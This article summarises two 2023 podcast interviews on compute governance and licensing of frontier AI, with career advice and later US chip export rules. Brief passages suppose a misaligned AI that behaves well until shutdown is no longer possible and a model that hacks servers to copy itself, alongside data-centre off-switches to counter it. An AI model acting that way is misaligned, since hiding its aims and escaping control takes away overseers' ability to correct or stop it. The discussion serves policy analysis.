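# Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung on The 80,000 Hours Podcast: compute governance and the regulation of frontier AI

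## The two interviews, the guests and their career advice

In June and July 2023, *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* released two long interviews on how governments might control the development of advanced artificial intelligence. In episode 155, Lennart Heim argued for governing AI through the specialised chips it needs. In episode 156, Markus Anderljung argued for licensing the developers of the most capable models. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation formerly part of the University of Oxford. Their proposals fit together, since Heim focused mostly on how a government could find the people building powerful AI and gain some leverage over them, and Anderljung on what it should then require of them.

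80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its founder, Benjamin Todd, explained in a May 2026 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*, that the name is about the length of a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The podcast started in June 2017, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In 2023 the organisation said the show covered the world's most pressing problems and how listeners could use their careers to solve them, which is why a conversation about chip firmware ends with advice on which degree to take.

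Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, talked to Heim for about two and three-quarter hours. Wiblin and Harris (2023) published the recording and a transcript on 22 June as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Wiblin warned listeners that Heim speaks even faster than he does and suggested slowing the audio down. 80,000 Hours released the second interview in July, in which Luisa Rodriguez talked to Anderljung for just over two hours. Heim spent about twenty minutes on jobs, and Anderljung spent about eight.

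Heim was a research fellow on GovAI's policy team. He had studied computer engineering at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich, according to the OECD's profile *Lennart Heim*, and had built embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. He also made forecasts for INFER, a US government forecasting programme, and advised Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI. His route into the subject explains much of his advice. He had decided early on that AI would be a big deal, but the only contribution he could imagine making as a hardware engineer was to build better AI chips. He thought that was a bad idea and dropped it. Later he noticed how heavily AI progress depended on computing power, and found almost nobody writing about the implications. He assumed he must be wrong, because smart people would already have the subject covered, but they didn't.

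Anderljung came to the field from the humanities, with two Cambridge degrees in the history and philosophy of science. Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung* lists senior consultant at EY Sweden and deputy director of GovAI among his earlier posts. He spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI. By the time of the interview he was GovAI's head of policy. Most of his conversation with Rodriguez is about a paper on regulating frontier models that he had just published with 25 co-authors.

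Both interviews followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Anderljung told Rodriguez that policy had gone better in the previous six months than he had expected, mainly because people had seen from ChatGPT that these systems matter and had begun to grasp how little anyone understands them. He counted the money going into AI as a negative, with Google and Microsoft now competing hard to build more systems. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked a Senate committee for regulation. Anderljung thought the leaders of at least some of the companies were sincere in such requests, which many people saw as a ploy to keep rivals out. The calls for regulation have continued. In September 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wanted outside governance, while Jensen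 Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, called the worries "made up".

### Compute, FLOP and frontier models

Heim acknowledged that his field had no settled definition of "compute". He uses the word to mean computational power and the hardware that supplies it, whether for developing AI systems or for running them. Most of that hardware is chips that do many simple calculations at once: graphics processing units (GPUs), the best known of which come from Nvidia, and Google's equivalent, tensor processing units. Heim prefers the general terms "AI chips" or "AI accelerators". Compute governance means using access to those chips, or knowledge of who has them, to shape how people develop and use AI.

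A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or dividing two numbers. Engineers measure the amount of calculation a job takes in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOPS. Heim said he had been fighting with newspapers that mixed up the two. The transcript of the Anderljung interview contains the same error, giving the proposed threshold for regulation as 10^26 "FLOPS" although the quantity is a total. A chip's speed also depends on the size of the numbers. It processes 8-bit numbers faster than 64-bit ones, and AI developers have been moving towards smaller numbers.

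The best AI chips of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 10^11 seconds, a little over 3,000 years, to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips working together without a pause would need about 116 days.

Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous amount of data. Heim had in mind training jobs that use more than a thousand chips for a couple of months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Anderljung used "frontier model" to mean a broadly capable model at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one now.

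### Heim: engineers who can translate

Heim told Wiblin that compute governance needed technical people above all. Think tanks, governments and the governance teams inside AI companies were all short of them, partly because engineers who worried about AI had hardly heard of governance until about a year before. They assumed they should work on alignment, the research problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Heim was glad to have them working on alignment, but he thought many could do more good on the political side, where few people knew how a chip works.

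Some of the open questions he listed come close to doctoral research. One is how a developer could prove to an outsider that it trained a model in a particular way, or that it did no such training. Others are how an operator can secure a data centre, which controls engineers could build into hardware, and whether those controls would survive an attack. This work needs hardware and software engineers, security specialists and cryptographers.

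Heim said AI governance rarely needs specialists to keep doing their old jobs. Someone who has spent years on compilers, the software that turns a program into instructions for a chip, won't be writing compilers in AI governance. But they know how software meets hardware, so they could help straight away with the design of export controls, the American rules on which chips may go to China. Someone from a semiconductor factory could help too, because they know which step of manufacturing is critical and which will be next. Heim advised specialists to become a little "agnostic" about their field and ask what they could contribute from it.

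The harder requirement is being able to step back. Heim said engineers can spend a working life on one component, and nobody sees the whole. He likes to ask people where they would set the threshold, given a chip's specifications and the goal of dampening a race between AI developers. Answering requires working out how the chip's properties bear on the behaviour of rivals, and hardly anyone can do every step alone. He described much of his own work as translation. He talked to technical people, worked out what their knowledge meant for governance, and explained it to policy people. When Wiblin suggested that the ideal recruit was technical and also good at law, policy and communication, Heim agreed, "ideally", but not all at once. He had known little about policy himself and had picked it up.

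For listeners under 30, he recommended studying electrical engineering with a focus on computer engineering, enough to understand how AI accelerators work. In his experience, it was easier to learn the technical side first and governance second. He cared less about the particular facts a student would learn than about learning how engineers approach problems. He also wanted people who had trained large models, because anyone drafting a rule needs to know how many chips a training run takes, how they connect and how much energy they draw, and confidentiality makes it hard to get those numbers from companies.

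Wiblin thought the matter too urgent to wait for students, and about half of the show's audience was over 30. Heim suggested that these older listeners try the work before changing careers. They could read, pick an open question, then use a sabbatical or a long holiday for a fellowship or a placement at a think tank or in Congress. Anyone who disliked it could go back. GovAI ran three-month fellowships for this purpose, and TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Heim conceded that many people who take the congressional route don't stay, because a job at Google has better hours and a nicer cafeteria, but he answered that government is where policy is made.

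Heim also qualified his emphasis on engineering, saying it reflected his own background. Wiblin mentioned lawyers and economists, and Heim welcomed both. He said that technical safety research is hard to enter without the right background, whereas almost any background has some use in governance.

Heim concluded from his own experience that a subject may be neglected because nobody has got to it yet, and that people should share a neglected idea and see how others respond. Wiblin pointed out that a few years earlier, the people thinking about AI governance with a long horizon numbered dozens at most, so it was unlikely that one of them both knew hardware and had the energy to start a research agenda. He added that others in government had probably worked on chips for years, since somebody had laid the groundwork for export controls. Heim agreed that an apparent gap in published work can mislead.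 He later learned that people had looked at compute before him, but they got stuck, or went into government and stopped talking to the outside world.

Wiblin also observed that people of fifty are busy solving the problems they spotted at twenty, so spotting the next ones falls largely to the young. Heim already felt this happening to him, and could hardly remember when he had last thought about the world ten or twenty years out rather than about urgent problems.

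Heim's last plea was for information security, which AI companies need to protect their models and governance researchers need because they handle more and more confidential material. The episode closes with a reading, about twenty minutes long, of Jarrah Bloomfield's career review of information security for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had earlier raised the related idea of a security business that would use machine-learning models to find vulnerabilities and get the owners of the affected systems to patch them before attackers found them. Heim preferred that the AI companies do this themselves.

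### Anderljung: many backgrounds, two paths

Anderljung said he would like to see "lots of people" working on AI governance, including those with training in economics, public policy and technical fields. He thought psychology and sociology would probably matter more later. Many of GovAI's staff had studied philosophy, which he valued mainly for the clear thinking it teaches. He also wanted mid-career people, and professors had begun writing to ask him how to enter the field. He was especially keen for young people to go into government, where so few officials understood the technology that a junior official who did could have a large effect.

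He then split the field into two paths. The first leads into policymaking, possibly to a post in the executive branch. People on this path usually take a relevant master's degree that employers see as prestigious, and along the way they do internships in a US congressional office or in the European Parliament or Commission. They then move on to schemes for newcomers. Anderljung named the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress in Washington, the European Commission's traineeship, and the British civil service's Fast Stream. He also suggested helping a political party with its AI policy.

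The second path, which he called the "thinky" one, is closer to his own. People on it try to work out what good policy would be, and they work in think tanks, universities and AI companies. GovAI offered several positions for this kind of work: the three-month fellowship, ideally ending in a draft paper on an important question; one-year posts for research scholars; and research fellowships of at least two years. He said that leaving Oxford had made hiring much easier for GovAI.

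Rodriguez asked whether someone starting out should spend five or ten years building general credentials or try to be useful at once. Anderljung disliked generic "career capital", the skills, contacts and reputation that a person can draw on later. He said it had to suit a particular kind of problem. Because policymakers were so curious about AI, he thought experience in AI policy would often be useful elsewhere too. An intern in a congressional office, he said, should make an interest in AI known, and might soon be one of the two people there who could speak about it. He felt that it was "go time". He would happily have traded an hour of work two years earlier for an hour now, because much of the earlier work had been preparation for decisions that politicians and companies were at last making.

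The two sets of advice differ less than their emphasis suggests, since Heim also said that nearly anyone could be useful. But they disagree about what a student should do next. Heim would have a twenty-year-old get an engineering degree first and learn policy later. Anderljung described a route of policy degrees and internships, with AI as the declared specialism from the start. Heim's plan takes years and is useful only if governments still lack engineers by then. Anderljung's is quicker, but it can produce people who are fluent in AI policy and cannot answer Heim's question about the chip. It also sits uneasily with his warning against collecting general credentials, because it begins with a prestigious master's. Presumably he would say that the degree is necessary to enter the field.

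Neither guest was a neutral adviser, since they had the same employer and both recommended its fellowship. Earlier in his interview, while discussing regulation, Anderljung also raised a problem with people moving from industry into government. A regulator short of expertise tends to hire from the companies it oversees, and so takes on people who share their outlook. He proposed a cooling-off period before a regulator's staff may join the industry, and perhaps also before industry staff may join the regulator. The second of these would delay some of the people Heim most wanted to recruit, those who know from working inside a company what a training run requires.

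### What became of the routes and the guests

GovAI's programmes have grown. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes the first year with cohorts in both Washington and London, and a plan to adapt the programmes to careers other than research and policy work, the two paths Anderljung outlined. Horizon took applications for a 2026 cohort of fellows. In the notes to an episode with Heim, ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, pointed listeners to that fellowship as a way to work on chip export controls in Washington.

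80,000 Hours has also moved further towards AI. In 2023 Wiblin introduced the podcast as a show about the world's most pressing problems, including AI. 80,000 Hours now describes it as offering "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence". Its hosts are Wiblin, Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi.

Anderljung stayed at GovAI and rose to become its director of policy and research, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. He has a degree in philosophy of science and has helped write detailed rules for frontier developers as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

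Heim left for RAND, an American policy research institute, and worked there from January 2024 to December 2025. He led its research on compute, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, and taught at its graduate school. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he described a job much like the translation he had discussed with Wiblin. He asks whether a trend in AI is linear or exponential, and when it is exponential, he thinks it is time to alert policymakers. His AI governance class had to read ten commandments for aspiring forecasters. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* still lists him as an adjunct fellow.

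## Heim on governing AI through computing power, and how long it can work

Heim argues that developers build AI systems from algorithms, data and compute, so a government that controls one of the three has some control over the result. Wiblin wondered whether talent should be on the list, but Heim counts it as something that improves the other three. Heim focuses on compute largely because algorithms and data are so easy to copy. Anyone who obtains an algorithm's code can duplicate it, and although data takes up more space, it can be copied too. Anyone can download Wikipedia, for example. A chip is a physical object, and while one program is using its full capacity, no other program can use it. Heim calls this property "excludability".

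Chips are also easy to count, and their number and speed determine the most computation their owner could do in a month. Algorithms have no comparable measure, and a dataset's size in gigabytes is a poor measure of its quality. Because quality varies, developers sometimes train on Wikipedia twice and try to leave out 4chan, a notoriously abusive message board.

The chip industry is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that matter for AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, by Heim's estimate, about 90% of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines for printing the smallest transistors. Chips will stay physical and countable whoever makes them, but this concentration could change. Heim called it a "state of affairs" for that reason, though he doubted it would change soon.

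All of this gives a government power over AI only if better AI needs more compute. Heim relied on scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. The compute used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months. He acknowledged that if someone found a way to train GPT-4 on a smartphone, he would have a hard time governing anything.

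Wiblin raised the concern that chips are in everything, so rules for AI would affect many other industries. Heim answered that he meant only the specialised chips in data centres, which are probably less than 1% of all chips, though a larger share of the world's computing power. Phones and laptops are too slow at this work to be a substitute. Some people online had put graphics cards on flags with the words "come and take it", and Heim said he didn't care about their one card, or even their hundred. Wiblin suggested renaming the field "supercomputer governance", and Heim cheerfully accepted.

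Heim saw three uses for compute in governance. A government can use it to learn who could build powerful systems, to distribute capacity to groups such as academics who can't afford their own, and to enforce rules, since a developer without chips can't train models. He had come to reject the idea that these uses add up to a complete system of regulation. A regulator can use a compute threshold to identify which developers to look at, but someone still has to decide what those developers must do, and Anderljung's licences are one way to set those requirements.

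### Thresholds, registries and customer checks

Suppose governments agree to require approval for training any model above a certain size. Heim's rough guide was that training such a model would take 5,000 chips for six months. The A100, an Nvidia chip common at the time, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers typical of AI training. Chips in a large cluster are idle much of the time while data reaches them, so this calculation assumes they achieve 40% of that rate. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds.

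5,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

That is roughly the training compute of GPT-4.

Heim wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and some knowledge of who was using them and perhaps for what. But a limit on the number of chips becomes outdated as chips improve. By the same calculation, about 1,600 of the best chips of 2023 would do the work of 5,000 A100s, and their owner would not appear in the registry. A limit on a cluster's combined speed would avoid this.

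Heim thought the scheme was manageable because few organisations order more than a thousand chips for a couple of months. He put the number below 100 and probably below 30. Most of them rent from cloud providers or are cloud providers themselves, so a regulator could deal with the providers. The regulator could start with voluntary reporting and make it compulsory later.

Cloud providers already know how many chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill for it, but they don't know what the chips were doing. Netflix can run on Amazon's servers, even though Amazon has a rival video service, because Amazon can't see its work. From the bill alone, a provider can't tell one large training run from ten small ones, or from a finished model answering questions. It can work out the largest model the customer could have trained, and Heim thought this went "a long way". Anderljung, in his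 interview with 80,000 Hours, wanted providers to also check that any very large customer either had a licence or was doing something that didn't require one.

American rules have since moved towards customer checks, though their aim is to keep Chinese firms from renting chips they are barred from buying. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires buyers there to vet their own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exporter must also confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In June two congressmen introduced a milder Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China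 AI Loophole* (2026).

The broadest rule came in November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced that it would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a delay of 90 days.

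This restriction depends on where a customer comes from, rather than on how much computing the customer does and for what purpose, which Heim would check. An American company could train the largest model in the world and comply with the November rule without disclosing either. Still, data centres that want the chips now have a strong reason to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, and Heim's registry would need the same information.

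Heim also wanted the police to have a direct line to cloud providers so they could get a harmful AI system turned off at once. His example was a model running a disinformation campaign, which would keep doing damage during slow legal proceedings. The authorities already stop some online drug markets by shutting off their servers at the data centre. Wiblin pointed out that this wouldn't work on a misaligned superintelligence, which would anticipate the shutdown and behave well until shutting it down no longer helped. The measure would address misuse and malfunction instead. Heim said he hadn't pushed the idea much and that there had been little reaction.

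Wiblin described a nightmare in which a model hacks into servers, runs copies of itself on them and uses those to hack into more. Heim was fairly optimistic that operators would notice. Data centres run at something like 80% of capacity or more, so the copies would slow down customers' jobs, and the customers would ask why. People noticed malicious software mining cryptocurrency on their computers in the same way, until its makers limited it to about 20% of the processor. Heim wanted data centres to have a "big red off switch" that cuts the power, because turning off virtual machines might not stop a cleverer program that is already escaping. He expected no provider to want one, because data centres compete on never going down.

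### Controls inside the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, or in the firmware that operates it, that limits or reports how people use the chip. The approach is attractive because few companies would have to cooperate. If Nvidia or TSMC built in such a function, most new AI chips would have it. Apple already does something similar with the iPhone, which runs only Apple's operating system and accepts only a Face ID sensor that Apple has paired with that phone.

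Nvidia has tried to restrict its own chips. Cryptocurrency miners, mostly mining Ethereum, were buying up the graphics cards that its gaming customers wanted. Ethereum's designers had chosen a calculation that depends on fast memory, so that special mining chips would offer little advantage. As a result, mining read the memory in a recognisable pattern. Nvidia wrote firmware that detected the pattern and slowed the card down. This worked for a while, but then Nvidia accidentally published a version without the limit. In 2022 hackers stole some of its source code, and people eventually worked out how to get round the restriction.

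Heim thought that recognising AI training would be much harder than recognising mining. Nvidia knew exactly which calculation it was looking for, and miners couldn't change it. AI developers change the size and design of their models all the time, and could do so deliberately to avoid detection. He also worried about what would happen if someone removed the limits from chips the United States had already sold to China, which would then have the full chips. How serious this would be depends largely on whether the attacker must open each chip and alter it with a laser or can update the firmware on all of them at once.

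Heim said that policymakers "just always love hardware" and that he spent some of his time talking them out of it. His rule of thumb was that "everything eventually gets broken" by someone with enough money. Apple took years to make the iPhone as secure as it is, and he guessed that anyone with $100 million could still find a way to listen in on one. He preferred to reuse security features that others had already tested, with remote checks or visits by inspectors to make sure they still worked.

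Keeping the chips in a cloud data centre removes part of the problem, because customers never touch the hardware and the provider can reinstall the firmware when each rental ends. The extreme version is a "compute bank", in which an international agency manages the data centres and decides who gets access, much as others had proposed for nuclear fuel. Heim didn't endorse the idea. He and Wiblin agreed that it raised serious questions about surveillance and the concentration of power but left them for another episode, which is a large omission for a proposal of this kind.

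Heim was more enthusiastic about using chips to verify how they had been used. He recommended Yonadav Shavit's paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which sets out a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can work out how much it could have computed. The developer then has to account for all of that computation, for example by proving that it trained one large model or ten small ones. Chips could store samples of their calculations for the inspector to examine later. Proving that a model was trained looked feasible to Heim, but it is harder to prove that the remaining chips were used only to answer users' questions or simulate the climate. This was one of the open problems he wanted recruits to work on. If it can be solved, rival companies or countries could keep to an agreed limit without having to trust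 one another.

Congress has taken up the simpler problem of locating chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters fit advanced chips with a way to detect whether they have been diverted to a forbidden country. The strictest option is for the chip to answer a signal sent over the internet. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server that sent the signal. Checking location avoids the difficulty of recognising AI training, but it still has Heim's security problem, because a smuggler who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could answer for it from somewhere else.

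The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

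The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections of the buyer's premises instead of location signals, according to the text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move things before the inspector arrives. In November negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text due in December.

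### When the approach expires

Wiblin told Heim that he didn't think any of this would be enough, because every year a given model needs fewer chips and those chips get cheaper. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Wiblin asked when someone could train it for $100,000.

The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000, which is almost exactly ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the compute a model needs every year, and that better hardware halves the price of compute every two years. Together, these halve the cost one and a half times a year, so the 1,000-fold fall would take about 6.6 years, until early 2030. Heim worked it out in his head and said seven to eight years.

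The figure for algorithms came from research on computer vision, and Heim was unsure whether it applied to language models. To show how much this matters, the table keeps his figure for hardware and gives the number of years from mid-2023 until a GPT-4-level run falls to each price.

| Cost of the run | Algorithms halve the compute every 2 years | Every year (Heim) | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
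| $10 million | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| $1 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| $100,000 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

Heim gave several reasons to expect delay. New ideas may get harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. Chips' memory has also improved more slowly than their speed. The chips of 2023 held 40 to 80 gigabytes, and the largest models took up between half a terabyte and a terabyte, so storing one could take seven to 25 chips. Wiblin accepted all this but replied that obstacles don't cause much delay when trends are exponential. If they make the run four times as expensive, the cost has to halve twice more, which takes 16 months. He also thought he had been generous in choosing $100,000, because many organisations can spend $1 million or $10 million. A latecomer can also save money by training on a stronger model's answers.

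Wiblin seems to have the stronger argument here. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a home-made GPT-4 would be possible by 2033. At Heim's own rates, the training run would cost a little under $3 million in December 2026, which a medium-sized company could afford. Neither of them was worried about GPT-4 itself, but a model that takes ten times as much compute would follow only 2.2 years later.

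The same trend makes a fixed compute threshold hard to justify. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 could be matched three years later with about 1.25 × 10^24, which would fall below a threshold of 10^25. A regulator worried about a particular ability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold, which brings in smaller and smaller companies, while a regulator who wants to watch only the leading companies has to keep raising it.

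Training compute also excludes inference, which Heim said already took up most AI compute. Anderljung mentioned that models do better on many tasks when told to reason step by step, which people discovered only after release. This reasoning uses more inference compute but no more training compute, so a model below the threshold can, on some tasks, catch up with one above it. This is a bigger problem for the threshold than for the customer checks, because cloud providers bill for chip time whether it is used for training or inference.

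### Leaders, laggards and AI defenders

Both guests replied that the leaders keep improving too. Heim borrowed two terms from a paper on data efficiency by Aaron Tucker, Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given capability, which is the access effect. But whoever has the most compute can use the same improvement to build a more capable system, which is the performance effect. A small lead can be worth a lot. Nobody will put a self-driving car on the road if it drives correctly only 98% of the time, and the first company to reach 100% might take the whole market.

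The trends Heim described imply that the leading developers would be far ahead of those who follow. If the compute used to train the largest models kept doubling every six months, the leaders would be using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 took by the time someone could train GPT-4 for $100,000. But a training run that large would cost $100 billion, even with chips ten times cheaper. Heim acknowledged that the doubling might not last, and the lead would grow more slowly if the doubling slowed.

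Anderljung reached a similar position without using the two terms. He said it matters whether a danger depends on absolute or relative ability. If a model can help someone make a new biological weapon, somebody else having a better model offers little protection. In other areas, the better model can protect people. If GPT-7 is used throughout the economy, it can probably counter most of what a criminal could do with GPT-4. He expected widely available models to stay one or two generations behind the most advanced ones, and wanted society to use that time to prepare for them.

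So the argument depends on how long the interval is. In 2023 Anderljung guessed that the best models anyone could download were "two years-ish" behind the leaders, and that the gap might widen a little as companies became more secretive. By late 2026 the gap had shrunk to months. Defenders still get the stronger models first, but they have far less time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has something comparable.

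Rodriguez asked whether it was misguided to have AI police other AI. Anderljung thought the worry reasonable but doubted that there was much choice. He took some comfort from the Internal Revenue Service, whose officials do an "OK job" of restraining investment banks even though the banks employ people who know the tax code better. Policing can be easier than evading the police, though the reverse is often true in computer security, where an attacker needs one hole and the defender has to close them all. Heim admitted that some kinds of attack give the attacker a big advantage.

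Wiblin took the idea to its extreme and pictured "sentinel AIs" watching the whole internet and striking whenever someone began to do something dangerous. He thought they would need permission to act violently on their own, because people think far too slowly to take part. This set off his "authoritarian alarms". It was about the most dangerous use of AI he could think of, but going without it seemed dangerous to him too. Heim replied that defence might turn out to be more manual than that, and that most people with access to guns don't set out to hurt anyone. He did not think the world was on track to prepare for it. The short lag of 2026 makes Wiblin's version harder to dismiss, because defenders who have less time before an ability spreads can leave less of the work to people.

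## Heim on chip export controls to China

When Heim spoke to Wiblin, the largest piece of compute governance in force was the set of export controls that the United States announced on 7 October 2022. They restrict sales to China of both the fastest AI chips and the machines it would need to make such chips itself. Heim says a government has to restrict both at once, because withholding chips achieves little if the buyer can make its own. The US government openly cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, its use of AI in human rights abuses against the Uighurs, and the risk that its military might use the technology too.

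The most advanced of these machines come from ASML, which already couldn't send them to China because it needed a Dutch export licence and the government "never got around to approving it". American companies supply the lasers and software for ASML's machines, so Washington could threaten to stop those supplies if the Dutch didn't adopt similar restrictions. By mid-2023 the Netherlands and Japan had adopted roughly the same restrictions, but said these had little to do with the American ones. The American rules also stop TSMC from making chips above certain limits for Chinese customers. Heim doubted that China could get round the controls by theft, because ASML's engineers practically live in the factories that use its machines and only a handful of people know how to keep one running.

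Heim was surer about the machine controls than about the chip controls, which he called "more debatable". He was positive about the chip controls overall but wanted some changes, and he would have preferred treaties. He liked that the controls left fewer developers to govern. He also thought they might weaken the "But China" reply he kept hearing when someone in the United States proposed regulating AI or slowing it down, since that reply is much less persuasive if China can't get the chips.

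Heim was not convinced that there was a race with China. He said he was no China expert and had come to the subject through chips. He thought people often exaggerated China's progress, and he expected its censorship rules to hold its companies back, though the army might not have to follow them. Wiblin had noticed that the less people know about China, the more they worry about a race with it. Heim's main point was that believing in a race matters even if there isn't one, because governments that think they are racing choose different policies. This is also an argument against the controls, because a country that loses access to an entire technology has good reason to conclude that it is in a race.

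### The interconnect loophole

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The condition on this interconnect bandwidth was meant to separate data-centre chips from consumer products. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working as one computer, whereas a gaming card mostly works alone. A limit on speed alone would have covered gaming cards immediately and, Heim guessed, MacBooks within five years.

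Nvidia kept its chips just as fast but cut their interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second, which let it sell China the A800 and H800. These were versions of the A100 and H100, which the export rule was meant to block. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, the analyst Gregory Allen said government sources had told him that officials knew the limits would keep out both original chips. Heim put the penalty for training on the slower versions at 10%, or 30% "if you're really lucky". A company that thinks AI is important will happily accept that. He wanted the penalty to be tenfold or more.

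He also explained why a proper limit would have a greater effect over time. Suppose China can buy only today's chips while everyone else's keep doubling in speed. After one doubling, a Chinese developer needs two chips to match one American chip, and after four it needs 16. If an American cluster of 1,000 chips also doubles in size four times, it has 16,000 new chips, and matching it takes 256,000 old ones, with all the extra electricity and cabling.

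This would be slow, however. If chips double in speed every two years, four doublings take eight years. By then, at the rate of algorithmic progress Heim assumed, a GPT-4-level run would cost about $400,000 even on chips that had not improved. So such a limit can keep a country behind the frontier without denying it any particular ability for long.

The 2022 rule let Nvidia make its China chips as fast as it liked, provided it limited the interconnect speed, so the penalty would stay at 10 to 30% indefinitely. Wiblin suggested that China's largest models would fall further and further behind, but Heim said they wouldn't under the rule as written. Heim wanted to restrict supercomputers. He was concerned about chips that can work with 10,000 others, not just 100, but nobody had found a good way to write that distinction into law. He recalled that an existing rule on supercomputers limited computing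 speed per square metre, which an owner could get round by moving the racks further apart.

### The rules since 2023

In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the H800, as Heim had asked. Ashley Lin and Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), said the department had realised its mistake within a month of the original rule but took until the following October to correct it. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100, which is fairly close to the tenfold penalty Heim wanted.

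But the new rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, which often matters more for inference than how fast the chip calculates. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in 2025, Heim explained that Nvidia had given the H20 six units of high-bandwidth memory where the H100 has five. It could move four terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip. The H20 was therefore very good for inference, though poor for training. Heim's advice in 2023 had been about training. By 2025, models that reason at length before answering had made inference far more important, and he had come to think that rules aimed only at training were too hard to get right.

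In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of the memory itself. News of the plan had leaked in July, and Chinese companies used the five months to stockpile memory.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of the Biden administration's last acts, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of some AI models. It was the closest any government has come to an idea Heim had mentioned to Wiblin, that chips should go only to countries that would enforce rules on their use. Lin and Heim welcomed the rule as a way to deal with smuggling and with Chinese data centres abroad, but it never came into operation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

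In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter to stop selling the H20 chip to China, which Heim called "a big success". By August it had agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and Trump was calling the chip "obsolete". Heim disagreed, and said his one request would be to reduce the quantity sold. Huawei was making perhaps 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s.

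The January 2026 rule departed much further from his advice. It allowed sales of the H200, which a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described as six times better than the best chip then available to China. The Commerce Department reviews licences case by case. Exporters must send the chips through the United States for testing, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff. Sales of each chip to China may not exceed 50% of its American sales.

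The cap still allows a great many chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips, or about 890,000 with the equivalent chips from its rival AMD. China's own factories would produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, a figure CNAS got by averaging two quite different estimates. The exports could also hurt American buyers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, because both need the same scarce memory.

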